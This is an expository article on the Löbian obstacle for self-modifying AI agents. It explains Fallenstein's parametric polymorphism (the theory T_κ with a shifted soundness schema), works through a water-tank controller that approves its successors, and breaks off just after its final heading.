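# Parametric polymorphism and model polymorphism in self-trusting agents

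## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot simply trust a copy of itself

Parametric polymorphism and model polymorphism are two constructions in mathematical logic. Both address how a program that acts only on what it can prove could approve building another program that reasons the same way. Logicians have known since the 1930s that a consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and a program that relies on such a theory runs into this limit as soon as it considers a copy of itself. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, came up with parametric polymorphism. Model polymorphism uses set theory to get a similar effect and has been implemented in a theorem prover, a program in which people write and check formal proofs.

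The problem comes from a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They call it "tiling" when an agent approves a successor of the same design, which can approve another in turn, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

### Theories, proofs, soundness

A theory is a set of axioms with the rules for deriving theorems from them. The most important one here is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA's axioms include x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, where x′ is the number after x, and a similar pair for multiplication. PA also has an induction axiom for every property its language can express: if 0 has the property, and x′ has it whenever x does, then every number has it. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s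 Incompleteness Theorems* notes that a machine can check whether any given formula is one of them.

A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. For example, here is a slightly compressed proof that 2 + 2 = 4. The axioms give 2 + 0 = 2. Therefore 2 + 1 = (2 + 0)′ = 3, and 2 + 2 = (2 + 1)′ = 4.

Arithmetic can also describe proofs. Kurt Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. Whether the number p codes a proof of the formula with code number f is then a question about two numbers, which a computer can settle. The notation □φ abbreviates the arithmetical statement "there is a number that codes a proof of φ in a given theory". If that theory is PA, □(2 + 2 = 4) is true, and PA proves it, because the proof above has a code number and PA can verify that this number codes a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. In the same way, whenever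 PA proves a formula φ, it also proves □φ. The difficulty is in getting from □φ back to φ.

A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Adding the axiom 2 + 2 = 5 to PA makes an inconsistent theory, because it proves both that statement and its negation and therefore, by ordinary logic, every other statement. PA's consistency can be written in arithmetic as ¬□(0 = 1), which means "PA does not prove that 0 equals 1".

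Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. A theory whose only axiom is 2 + 2 = 5 never contradicts itself, because nothing in it fixes what "+" means, but it is unsound because that axiom is false of the natural numbers. Practically every mathematician considers PA sound, since its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules lead from truths to truths.

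The language of arithmetic has no formula that means "true", so "everything PA proves is true" cannot be written as a single formula. The nearest substitute is a theory's soundness schema, an infinite set of axioms with one for every formula φ(x). Each axiom says that for every number x, if the theory proves φ(x), then φ(x). From here on, one theory "trusts" another when it proves the other's soundness schema. Full self-trust would mean that a theory proves its own soundness schema.

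### The agent and its case for a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent takes an action only if it has found a proof in its theory that the action achieves its goal. Otherwise it takes a harmless fallback action, such as doing nothing. For example, if the goal is that a reservoir never overflows, the agent opens a sluice only once it has proved that doing so keeps the water below the top of the wall.

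The same rule covers building another agent, since that is also an action. It also covers rewriting the agent's own code and, on a strict reading, leaving that code alone. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), treat an agent that does nothing as one that rewrites itself into an identical agent. Tomorrow's version of the agent is therefore also a successor, and today's version has to justify handing control to it.

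Yudkowsky gave a reason for demanding proofs when he announced the draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. If every rewrite carries an independent chance of catastrophe, the total risk grows with each one. An agent that rewrites itself a thousand times, at a risk of one in a thousand each time, has only about a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Proofs don't add risk at each step, because if the axioms are true, the thousandth conclusion is as safe as the first. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the work is far from any realistic system, but defended it by analogy with chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from building a chess machine, but someone who can't explain even that much is confused about the game. A commenter objected that the model was one of an enormous number of possible models of a self-improving system, so work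 on it was unlikely to bear on whatever people actually build. The reply was that a first formal model is useful because it makes its own shortcomings easy to state. That seems right as a defence of doing the logic, but it mostly leaves the objection about relevance unanswered.

Now suppose that the agent, the parent, considers building a successor with the same goal, the same rule for acting and a much better search for proofs. The parent has to prove that building it achieves the goal. The natural argument goes like this:

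1. The successor's code lets it take an action b only after it has checked a proof that b achieves the goal. The parent can establish this by reading the code.
2. So whatever action b the successor takes, □(b achieves the goal), where □ refers to proofs in the successor's theory.
3. So b achieves the goal.
4. So building the successor achieves the goal.

(The successor may also find no proof and take its fallback action. The parent has to show separately that this would do no harm.)

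Reading code and doing ordinary logic is enough for every step here except the one from line 2 ("the successor has a proof of it") to line 3 ("it is so"). That step needs the soundness schema for the successor's theory. A human designer takes the same step without noticing, because the designer believes the theory is sound.

The parent needs a general principle about proofs because it doesn't know which action the successor will take. If it knew the action and had the successor's proof, it could check the proof line by line and reach the conclusion itself. But a parent that could work out every later action and proof in advance would have little reason to build a better reasoner. So it has to reason about all the actions the successor might take based on proofs that nobody has found yet.

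### What Gödel and Löb rule out

Two theorems bear on the passage from proof to truth. Both concern theories that include PA and whose axioms a computer can recognise.

- **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem**: if such a theory is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.
- **Löb's theorem**: if such a theory proves □φ → φ, where □ refers to its own proofs, then it already proves φ.

If parent and successor use the same theory, the parent needs the soundness schema for the theory it reasons in. One instance of the schema, with 0 = 1 in place of φ, is "if the theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, this amounts to "the theory does not prove 0 = 1", which means that the theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the theory can prove this only if it is inconsistent.

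Adding the missing schema as a set of new axioms doesn't help. If the new axioms concern proofs in the old theory, the agent has moved to a stronger theory, and the same problem arises for a successor that uses the stronger theory. Fallenstein and Soares point out that one can also write down a theory whose axioms include the soundness schema for the theory itself. Such a theory is well defined but inconsistent, so an agent that used it could prove that any action achieves the goal.

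The agent doesn't need the instance about 0 = 1, only those of the form "if there is a proof that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal", but Löb's theorem limits these too. Löb found the theorem in 1955 while answering a question of Leon Henkin's about sentences that assert their own provability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only in the trivial case where it proves φ anyway. So the parent can prove the instances it needs for every action b only if it can already prove that every action achieves the goal, including both opening all the sluices and closing all the sluices. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, where the agent compares each action with its fallback, the parent would have to prove that the fallback is the worst choice available.

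None of this is evidence that the successor is unsafe. If PA is sound, a successor that acts on proofs in PA does exactly what the four-line argument claims, and anyone who believes PA is sound can see this from outside. In a 1951 lecture quoted in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, Gödel said that someone who perceives with certainty that a set of axioms is correct also perceives that they are consistent, and so knows something the axioms do not yield. The designer has this extra knowledge, but the agent is confined to its axioms, so it rejects rewrites that are obviously fine, even the one that changes nothing. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

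*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, but adds that he gave no positive tiling result on that basis. Fallenstein and Soares are warier, because an agent with enough confidence in its successor can put off pressing a button for ever, with each version leaving the job to the next. That reasoning doesn't depend on formal proofs, so weakening the standard of proof may avoid the problem from Löb's theorem without settling when an agent trusts its successor too much.

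### The descending chain

The theorems prevent a consistent theory from proving its own soundness, but they allow it to prove the soundness of a weaker theory. Let PA+1 be PA together with the soundness schema for PA, let PA+2 be PA+1 together with the soundness schema for PA+1, and so on. If PA is sound, so is every theory in this sequence, because each one adds only axioms asserting the soundness of the previous theory, which is sound.

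A parent that uses PA+7 can trust a successor that uses PA+6. The successor acts only on proofs in PA+6, and the parent has, as axioms, "if PA+6 proves φ(x), then φ(x)", so the parent can prove that whatever the successor does achieves the goal. The successor can build an agent that uses PA+5 on the same grounds. After seven rewrites, the agent uses plain PA, which has no such axioms for any theory in the sequence, so it cannot justify another successor in this way. Fallenstein and Soares construct the same descending sequence on top of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and remark that it "does not seem particularly satisfactory".

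Starting from PA plus a billion would be enough for many purposes, since the trust would run out only long after anyone cared. It would still be odd that each agent has to be weaker than its parent, and the weakness is real. One example comes from a game in which a player cuts heads off a hydra, a finite branching tree that grows new branches after each cut. The player always wins, whatever the order of the cuts. PA proves this for each particular height of hydra, but it does not prove the single statement that covers all heights. PA+1 does, because it can show that PA has a proof for each height and that whatever PA proves is true. An agent that steps down from PA+1 to PA loses that theorem and many like it, though nothing about its job requires the loss. A designer who accepts PA+7 has no reason to prefer a successor that uses PA+6, except that the parent's argument requires one.

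Starting from an infinite ordinal still gives only a finite chain of successors. The ordinals continue the counting numbers past all the finite ones, with ω, then ω+1, ω+2, and eventually ω+ω and far beyond. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes a similar series of extensions of ZFC, which adds statements of consistency instead of soundness schemas and can go on through a vast range of infinite ordinals before the language of set theory can no longer capture the result. Let PA+ω be the theory with all the axioms of PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and so on. A parent that uses PA+ω can trust PA+n for every finite n, so it can build a successor that uses PA+n with n as large as a billion or more. But it has to choose a particular n, and the countdown from there is finite. Starting at a higher ordinal only delays this, because each successor must use a smaller ordinal than its parent, and every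 descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. For example, one can go from ω+2 to ω+1 and then to ω, but the next step down is to a finite number.

An infinite sequence of theories, each with the soundness schema for the next as its axioms, does not solve the problem. It would give every parent a successor that it trusts, without any loss of strength, but the first theory would be inconsistent. Because all the theories have the same form, the first can prove that any proof in it becomes a proof in the second when every index is raised by one. Since the first theory also proves the second sound, it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is therefore inconsistent.

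A satisfactory design would let a successor use the same theory as its parent, with no limit on the number of rewrites. It would also avoid false trust, which means approving successors on the basis of a contradiction or a circular promise. Löb's theorem rules out achieving this through full self-trust. Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism returns to the countdown, but every agent in the line uses the same theory, T_κ. The constant κ stands for the number of steps that remain, and none of the agents can prove what number it is.

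## The theory with an unknown number of remaining steps

Fallenstein first published the idea on the web forum LessWrong in August 2012 and needed several attempts to get it right. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012) turns the problem of self-rewriting into a game. In each round the player sees a program and either stops or accepts it. Accepting doubles the stakes and lets that program make the next decision. Some programs self-destruct, and others accept programs that do. A careful player therefore accepts only programs that never self-destruct and that are just as careful about what they accept.

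The post starts from the observation that Gödel's and Löb's theorems belong to a family of impossibility results that rest on self-reference. The family also includes Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts, and Tarski's proof that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. The usual way round such a result is a hierarchy, such as a series of truth predicates, each covering the language below it. For Gödel and Löb, the hierarchy is the series of theories PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on. Fallenstein suggested that one can often get a bit further with objects that exist on many levels of the hierarchy at once, and called this "the parametric polymorphism trick".

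The name comes from programming. White (2016) explains in *Parametricity* that polymorphism allows a single piece of code to work with several types of data, and that it is parametric when all the instances behave uniformly. For example, a function that counts the items in a list never inspects them, so the same code works for lists of numbers and lists of names. Fallenstein gives a closer analogy, the function that returns its input unchanged. No function can take itself as input in Alonzo Church's simple theory of types, but this one can in polymorphic versions of the theory, because the same code acts as a function at one type and as its own input at a lower type. In the logical construction, a number κ takes the place of the type, and a proof that leaves κ unspecified works for every value of κ.

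Fallenstein's first theory was PA with an extra constant κ and, for every formula φ that does not mention κ, the axiom "if PA+κ proves φ, then φ". Replacing κ with 4 throughout a proof in this theory gives a proof in PA+5, replacing it with 5 gives a proof in PA+6, and so on. A reader's question exposed a gap in the argument that an agent could use this theory to approve a copy of itself. The argument replaced κ with κ−1 inside a quoted formula, but that step required a definite numeral, such as 7, and the theory does not determine the value of κ−1.

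*How to cheat Löb's Theorem* (2012), which Fallenstein posted a day later, builds the replacement into the axioms. The theory refers to itself instead of the hierarchy PA+κ, and if it proves something about κ, its axioms allow the same conclusion about κ−1. Fallenstein soon noticed that this version was too narrow, because each axiom concerned a single complete statement and an agent has to reason about all the programs it might accept. Allowing a free variable in the axioms removed that limitation. T_κ is the theory in this form, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

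### The axioms of T_κ

T_κ starts from PA and adds the symbol κ to its language. Like 0, κ names one particular natural number, but no axiom determines which one. The induction axioms also cover properties that mention κ, such as "x is smaller than κ".

The other axioms of T_κ are the shifted soundness schema. For every formula φ(x, κ), which may mention κ but need not, there is the axiom:

If κ > 0, then for every number x: if T_κ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ−1).

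Here φ(x, κ−1) is the formula φ(x, κ) with κ−1 in place of every κ. When x isn't needed, φ(κ) is enough.

For example, let x be the code number of a program that controls a reservoir's sluices, and let φ(x, κ) mean "program x keeps the reservoir from overflowing for κ days". If κ is positive and T_κ proves that some program is safe for κ days, the axiom implies that the program is safe for κ−1 days. The free variable x lets the axiom cover every program for which such a proof exists, including programs that nobody has written yet. Without it, T_κ would have a separate axiom for each program and could not combine them into a claim about all programs.

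The letter κ has two easily confused roles in the axiom. In "κ > 0" and "φ(x, κ−1)" it names a number. In "T_κ proves φ(x, κ)" the subscript is part of a label, and the other κ is only a letter in a quoted formula, which the axiom mentions through its code number. Reading κ as 15 therefore changes the axiom to "for every x, if T_κ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, 14)", with the quoted formula left as it was. The resulting theory trusts T_κ rather than itself.

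The diagonal lemma, a standard tool from Gödel's work, allows the axioms of T_κ to mention proofs in T_κ without making the definition circular. In its simplest form, the lemma states that for every formula A(y) there is a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to A(g), where g is the code number of G. A version with an extra variable does the same for formulas that express properties of numbers.

To apply the lemma to T_κ, we write a formula meaning "z is the code number of an axiom of PA, or of an instance of the shifted schema in which 'proves' means 'proves from the axioms that formula y picks out'". The lemma then gives a version of this formula in which y is the formula's own code number, and that version defines the axioms of T_κ. A program that prints its own source code works in a similar way. A computer can recognise the axioms of T_κ, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply to T_κ.

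T_κ is well defined, but that doesn't show it is safe to use, because the same lemma also yields the inconsistent theory that has its own soundness schema among its axioms.

### Why the axioms are true whatever κ is

A statement is "true at n" if it is true of the natural numbers when κ stands for n. For example, "κ is even" is true at 4 and false at 5. Every theorem of T_κ is true at every n. *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* proves this in a single paragraph, by induction on n.

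When κ is 0, the axioms of PA are true because PA is sound. Every axiom in the shifted schema begins with "if κ > 0", which is false, so the axiom is vacuously true. The rules of logic preserve truth, so every theorem of T_κ is true when κ is 0.

Now suppose that every theorem of T_κ is true at n, and take any axiom from the schema at n+1. The condition κ > 0 is satisfied. Suppose that T_κ proves φ(κ). Then φ(κ) is true at n by assumption, so φ(n) is true. When κ stands for n+1, φ(κ−1) is φ(n), so the axiom's conclusion is true, and so is the axiom. Since this holds for every axiom in the schema, all the axioms of T_κ are true at n+1, and so are all the theorems.

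If κ is read as 1, for example, the schema means that whatever T_κ proves is true when κ is read as 0, which the first step of the induction has established. If κ is read as 2, it means that whatever T_κ proves is true when κ is read as 1, which the next step has established. The reading of κ affects whether the theorems are true but not which theorems T_κ proves, because a proof is a finite list of formulas that exists however κ is read.

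The free variable adds one small step. An axiom about every number x is true if it is true for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each of these numbers has its own numeral, so the argument above applies separately to φ(0, κ), φ(1, κ), φ(2, κ) and the rest.

This proof is carried out outside T_κ and relies on the soundness of PA. It also uses the notion "true at n" for arbitrary formulas, which the language of arithmetic cannot express. An agent that reasons in T_κ therefore cannot use the proof to conclude that all the theorems of T_κ are true. A designer can, and so has a reason to let the agent use T_κ.

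### What T_κ proves about its own consistency

Let φ be the statement 0 = 1. It does not mention κ, so the shift leaves it unchanged, and the axiom becomes "if κ > 0 and T_κ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". PA proves that 0 is not 1. So T_κ proves:

If κ > 0, then T_κ is consistent.

PA proves statements of this kind about itself only under a condition that already implies PA's consistency. In T_κ, κ > 0 is such a condition.

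A larger κ gives more. For every number n, T_κ proves:

If κ > n, then T_κ together with the axiom κ ≥ n is consistent.

The proof, which goes through inside T_κ, uses the schema with "κ < n" as φ(κ):

1. Suppose that κ > n, but that T_κ together with κ ≥ n is inconsistent.
2. Then T_κ alone refutes κ ≥ n, so T_κ proves κ < n.
3. Since κ > 0, the schema gives κ−1 < n, and therefore κ ≤ n.
4. This contradicts κ > n.

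So if κ is at least 11, T_κ is consistent with κ being at least 10. Because the schema allows a free variable, T_κ proves this in a single theorem for all n, with n+1 in place of 11 and n in place of 10. The countdown comes from the case where n is κ−1, which says that if any steps remain, it is consistent with T_κ that one fewer remains.

The loss of a step is unavoidable. Suppose that T_κ could prove "if κ ≥ 10, then T_κ together with κ ≥ 10 is consistent". Then T_κ together with κ ≥ 10 would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. But it is consistent, since all its axioms are true when κ is 10.

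### Why T_κ cannot prove that a step remains

If T_κ proved κ > 0, it would prove its own consistency outright, and by Gödel's theorem it would then be inconsistent. The soundness proof shows more directly that T_κ does not prove κ > 0, because every theorem of T_κ is true when κ is interpreted as 0, but κ > 0 is false then.

T_κ cannot prove an upper limit on κ either. It cannot prove κ < 1,000, because that statement is false when κ is 1,000, and the same is true of any other limit. So if T_κ proves that a program is safe for κ days, the program is safe for any number of days the designer chooses.

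Adding the axiom κ = 12 to T_κ would give an agent the missing information. The addition is harmless, and the resulting theory proves that T_κ is consistent. Its schema still refers to proofs in T_κ, however, so an agent that used the new theory could trust a successor that used T_κ, but not one that used the new theory. The step from PA to PA+1 has the same limitation.

Writing κ > 0 into the definition, so that the schema refers to proofs in the enlarged theory, is much worse. The schema's instance for 0 = 1 then lets the enlarged theory prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. The soundness proof also fails at its first step, because the enlarged theory is false when κ = 0, which leaves no reason to believe its schema when κ = 1.

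*An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* considers adding infinitely many axioms to Fallenstein's first theory, namely κ > 1, κ > 2, κ > 3 and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of them, and some natural number satisfies those, so no proof reaches a contradiction. This worried one reader, who had shown that the original theory proves "κ = 0 or this theory is consistent". If the theory also proved κ > 10, it would seem to prove its own consistency. Fallenstein replied that the derivation was correct for the original theory but would fail for the enlarged one.

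The same addition to T_κ is also consistent, provided the schema still refers only to T_κ. But no natural number satisfies all the new axioms, so κ would no longer stand for an actual number of steps.

### What T_κ proves about ordinary arithmetic

T_κ and PA prove exactly the same statements that do not mention κ, such as "there are infinitely many primes".

T_κ proves everything PA proves, since it contains PA. Conversely, given a proof in T_κ of a statement ψ that does not mention κ, we can replace κ with 0 everywhere except inside quoted formulas. The axioms that came from PA are still axioms of PA. Every axiom from the shifted schema now begins with "if 0 > 0", so PA can prove it whatever the rest of the axiom says about proofs in T_κ. The steps still follow the rules of inference, and the last line is still ψ because ψ does not contain κ. Adding short proofs of the axioms that begin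 with "if 0 > 0" therefore gives a proof of ψ in PA.

This also shows that T_κ is consistent if PA is, because any proof of 0 = 1 in T_κ could be converted into one in PA. The argument only rearranges formulas, so it needs no notion of truth, and PA can carry it out. The soundness proof is more demanding but establishes more, since a consistent theory can still prove false statements about how long a program is safe.

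Fallenstein's first theory matched PA+1 in the same way. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* calls this "rather weak", but also remarks that a version starting from plain PA would look more natural. T_κ is such a version, so it is weaker still, and an agent using it can prove less unconditionally.

T_κ can recover much of the loss by proving conditional statements. Like PA, it cannot prove that the player in the hydra game always wins, but it proves "if κ > 0, then the player beats every hydra". Let φ(x) be "the player beats every hydra of height x". PA can verify that for every x there is a proof of φ(x) in PA, and such a proof is also a proof in T_κ. If κ > 0, the schema lets us infer "for every x, φ(x)" from "for every x, T_κ proves φ(x)".

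The same reasoning works for anything PA+1 proves. If κ > 0, whatever PA proves is true, because T_κ proves it too. This is the soundness schema that PA+1 adds to PA, so whenever PA+1 proves ψ, T_κ proves "if κ > 0, then ψ". The argument then repeats one level up. Suppose κ > 1 and PA+1 proves ψ. Then T_κ proves "if κ > 0, then ψ", and the schema yields "if κ−1 > 0, then ψ". Since κ−1 is positive, ψ follows. So if κ > 1, whatever PA+1 proves is true, which is what PA+2 adds to PA+1.

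Repeating this argument shows that T_κ together with the axiom κ = n proves everything that PA+n proves. It proves no other statements that don't mention κ, as one can check by substituting n for κ in the proofs, just as substituting 0 reduced T_κ to PA. The single theory T_κ therefore covers the whole countdown from PA+n to PA, and an agent's place in the countdown depends on the value of κ, which T_κ does not fix.

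### Where Löb's argument breaks down

Working through the short proof of Löb's theorem for T_κ shows how the shift prevents harm. Let □ denote provability in T_κ, and let C be any statement that someone hopes to prove by abusing the theory's self-trust.

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that T_κ proves equivalent to "□L → C".
2. Suppose □L. Then T_κ proves L, and so it also proves □L → C.
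3. T_κ also proves □L, because it can verify any proof that exists. Combining this with step 2 gives □C.
4. If □C implies C, then C follows.
5. So □L → C. This is equivalent to L, so T_κ has now proved L. It can verify this proof, which gives □L, and therefore C.

T_κ can carry out the first three steps without special axioms. Only step 4 needs trust. In a theory with its own soundness schema, step 4 is available for every C, including 0 = 1, which makes the theory inconsistent. In T_κ, the schema gives 0 = 1 only on the condition that κ > 0. The argument needs L but yields only "if κ > 0, then L", so it cannot continue.

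The axioms need the shift from κ to κ−1 as well as the condition κ > 0. Without the shift, they would read "if κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ)". Let C be "κ = 0", and suppose that the theory proves C. If κ were positive, the axiom would give κ = 0, a contradiction, so κ = 0. This supplies step 4 of Löb's argument, and the remaining steps show that the theory proves κ = 0. The theory is still consistent, since its axioms are true when κ = 0, but its special axioms can never be used because it has proved that no steps remain.

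With the shift, the same attempt fails because the schema always gives φ(κ−1) where Löb's argument requires φ(κ). Suppose that T_κ proves κ = 0. If κ > 0, the schema now gives κ−1 = 0, so κ is 1. T_κ can therefore prove "if □(κ = 0), then κ ≤ 1", but step 4 requires the conclusion κ = 0. Using "κ ≤ 1" as C instead gives the conclusion κ ≤ 2.

If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ+1), the schema gives φ(κ), so starting one step higher cancels the shift. If every theorem φ(κ) came with a matching theorem φ(κ+1), T_κ would therefore trust all its own theorems whenever κ > 0, and it would be inconsistent, like the theory without the shift. The infinite sequence of theories in which each trusts the next is inconsistent for a similar reason.

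If T_κ proves φ(κ), it also proves "if κ > 0, then φ(κ−1)", but it does not always prove φ(κ+1). For example, T_κ proves "if κ > 0, then T_κ is consistent". Replacing κ with κ+1 gives "if κ+1 > 0, then T_κ is consistent". Since κ+1 is always positive, T_κ would then prove its own consistency unconditionally, which it cannot do. The replacement fails because κ names a single number, and the axioms of T_κ do not apply to κ+1 in the same way.

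Löb's theorem still holds for T_κ, so if T_κ proves □C → C, it also proves C. Like every theorem of T_κ, C is then true at every n. T_κ can prove □C → C for some statements where this is useful. Suppose it proves both that C(κ) holds when κ = 0 and that C(κ−1) implies C(κ) when κ > 0. If C(κ) is provable and κ > 0, the schema gives C(κ−1), and C(κ) follows. If κ = 0, C(κ) holds anyway. So T_κ proves □C → C, and by Löb's theorem it proves C(κ). Ordinary induction outside T_κ gives the same result, because C holds at 0 and, whenever it holds at a number, it holds at the next.

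## How an agent uses the theory to approve its successor

When an agent that reasons in T_κ relies on another agent's proof of a statement about κ, it may conclude the statement only about κ−1. It therefore needs a goal for which the statement about κ−1 is enough. Fallenstein found one in the doubling game. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* defines a program as safe for n steps if no chain of at most n programs, starting with that program and with each accepting the next, ends in one that self-destructs. So a program is safe for one step if it never self-destructs, and safe for two steps if it also never accepts a program that does. Every program is safe for zero steps. Fallenstein's agent accepts a program only if it finds a proof that the program is safe for κ steps. Otherwise it takes its winnings, which ends the game harmlessly.

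The same idea works outside the game if time passes in steps. The agent's goal at time t is that the world is safe from now until κ steps from now, which means at times t, t+1 and so on up to t+κ. Its criterion of action is:

The agent takes an action b only if T_κ proves that taking b in the present state keeps the world safe from t to t+κ. If it finds no such proof, it takes the fallback action.

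An action consists of something the agent does to the world and the choice of a program to take over at time t+1, which may be its present program. The agent doesn't need to know the value of κ, because it only has to find a proof of a formula containing the symbol κ.

### The approval, line by line

Suppose that the parent is in control at time t. It considers an action b that does something harmless to the world and hands control to a successor. The successor has the same theory and the same criterion, but it may search for proofs much faster. The parent has to prove in T_κ that b keeps the world safe from t to t+κ, and it can do so as follows:

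1. What b does to the world keeps it safe at time t. The parent works this out from the rules of the world.
2. If κ = 0, the period from t to t+κ consists of time t alone, so line 1 is all the parent needs.
3. Suppose instead that κ > 0. At time t+1 the successor takes some action c. Its code shows that c is either the fallback action or an action with a proof in T_κ that c keeps the world safe from t+1 to t+1+κ.
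4. If c is the fallback action, the world stays safe, because the fallback is harmless in any safe state.
5. If there is such a proof, the shifted soundness schema gives its conclusion with κ−1 in place of κ. Since t+1+(κ−1) is t+κ, it follows that c keeps the world safe from t+1 to t+κ.
6. Together with line 1, this makes the world safe from t to t+κ.

In line 5, the parent infers that a statement is true from the successor's proof of it. An agent using PA cannot make this inference. The parent loses one step by using the schema, but the successor starts one step later and looks equally far ahead, so its proof reaches one step beyond the period the parent cares about.

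The parent doesn't know which action c will be or what state the world will be in by then, so it uses the free variable x in the schema to encode both.

The argument also leaves out who controls the world at time t+2. The successor has to handle that, because it can choose its own successor only if it has a proof that the choice keeps the world safe from t+1 to t+1+κ. It can find this proof by going through the same six lines with t+1 in place of t.

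The length of the proof hardly depends on how powerful the successor is. Fallenstein's agent searches the first 3^^^3 theorems of its theory, a number with far too many digits to write down. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* claims that this agent would accept both itself and a version that searches the first 4^^^^4. The original proof of this claim had the gap that led to T_κ, but the reason given for the claim still applies. The only fact about the successor's search that matters is that whatever it accepts has a proof. The parent couldn't reach this conclusion by simulating the successor, because it would run out of time long before the successor finished.

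In the discussion under that post, Yudkowsky turned this into a requirement, the "Vingean Principle", that a parent should reason about its successor's actions and sensor readings only in general terms. If the parent had to consider each possible combination of actions, readings and states separately, it could approve only a successor far smaller than itself, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the successor's size.

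### A tank at three values of κ

Suppose a controller must keep the level in a tank below 10. At each step it can pump in 3 units, drain 3 units (or whatever is left) or do nothing. It also names the program that will control the next step. The fallback action is to close both valves permanently, which leaves the level where it is. The level "at time 20" means the level after the controller has acted at time 20.

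At time 20, the parent takes its turn with the level at 5. The parent considers pumping in 3 units, which would bring the level to 8, and handing over to a successor that is better at searching for proofs.

If κ is 0, the parent only has to show that the level is below 10 at time 20. The level is 8 then, so the action passes regardless of what the successor does later.

If κ is 1, the parent has to cover times 20 and 21. The successor either closes the valves at time 21, which leaves the level at 8, or acts on a proof that the level stays below 10 from time 21 to time 21+κ, which is 22 here. The schema lets the parent conclude that the level stays below 10 only for time 21, but that is the only time it still has to cover.

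If κ is 3, the parent has to cover times 20 to 23. The successor's proof now concerns times 21 to 24, and the schema gives the parent times 21 to 23.

| Value of κ | Times the parent must cover | Times in the successor's theorem | Times the schema gives the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 21 | none |
| 1 | 20–21 | 21–22 | 21 |
| 3 | 20–23 | 21–24 | 21–23 |

The parent doesn't know which row of this table applies, so instead of going through the rows it uses one proof with only two cases, κ = 0 and κ > 0. It also doesn't work out that the successor must not pump again at time 21. Pumping then would bring the level to 11, so the successor can't find a proof that pumping is safe.

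Because the agent doesn't know κ, it can't approve a successor that is safe only for a while. The first row shows that if κ is 0, the parent's goal is satisfied even if it hands the tank to a program that pumps at every step, because the level is still 8 at time 20. But the parent can hand over the tank only if it has a proof, and every theorem of T_κ is true at every value of κ. The statement "The level stays below 10 from 20 to 20+κ" is false of this program when κ is 1, so T_κ doesn't prove it. T_κ also doesn't prove the statement for a program that holds the level at 8 until time 1,000 and then pumps, because it is true for κ up to 979 but false when κ is 980.

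The tank example also shows why the deadline has to move. Suppose all the controllers had the same deadline, 20+κ, and each had to keep the tank safe only until then. If κ is 3, the parent again has to cover times 20 to 23. The successor's theorem now covers times 21 to 23, but the schema reduces this to times 21 and 22. The argument fails because nothing covers time 23.

Dropping the deadline creates a problem when κ = 0. If the successor acts only on proofs that the level stays below 10 for ever, the schema gives the parent that whole statement when κ > 0, because κ doesn't occur in it. But when κ = 0 the parent can't use the schema, and line 1 covers only the present step. The parent would then have to prove permanent safety without trusting the successor. It can't dismiss this case, because T_κ doesn't prove κ > 0.

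### Compared with the agent that runs out

If an agent that uses PA+7 manages the same tank at time 20, its successors use weaker and weaker theories until the one at time 27 uses plain PA. That controller can still approve a simple program whose behaviour it can analyse directly, such as one that drains 3 units whenever the level is above 6 and otherwise does nothing. But it can't use the general argument to approve any controller that acts on proofs, including itself. If it finds nothing else to approve, it closes the valves.

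Each agent in the descending line can prove that the tank is safe forever, but the line has only finitely many agents. If the agents use T_κ instead, the line can go on indefinitely and every agent has the same theory, but each can prove only that the tank is safe for κ steps.

Simpler methods also allow an endless line of successors. A program can contain a description of its own source code, a technique known as quining, and accept any program that matches it. This alone allows only exact copies. In the discussion under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Wei Dai proposed a more flexible program that would also accept faster or smaller versions of itself, as long as they were provably equivalent. Fallenstein replied that requiring a successor never to do anything its parent wouldn't do seems limiting if the aim is to build something better.

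Yudkowsky had a different objection, which was that all the quining approaches he and Herreshoff had considered needed one rule for modifying oneself and another for acting on the world. An agent with two such rules might rewrite its own memory but have no way to approve an identical machine it had built out of transistors, because the machine would count as part of the world. Under the criterion for T_κ, starting a program and opening a valve both have to pass the same test, which is whether the world stays safe for κ steps.

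*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) gets basic tiling in another way, by having a program prove that there will be proofs of safety in the future instead of proving safety directly. The post says the result is likely to be brittle, and that a reader of Fallenstein's suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

### Why the tank is safe without a time limit

For someone outside the system, "safe for κ steps" is as strong a guarantee as "safe forever", even though κ might be 0.

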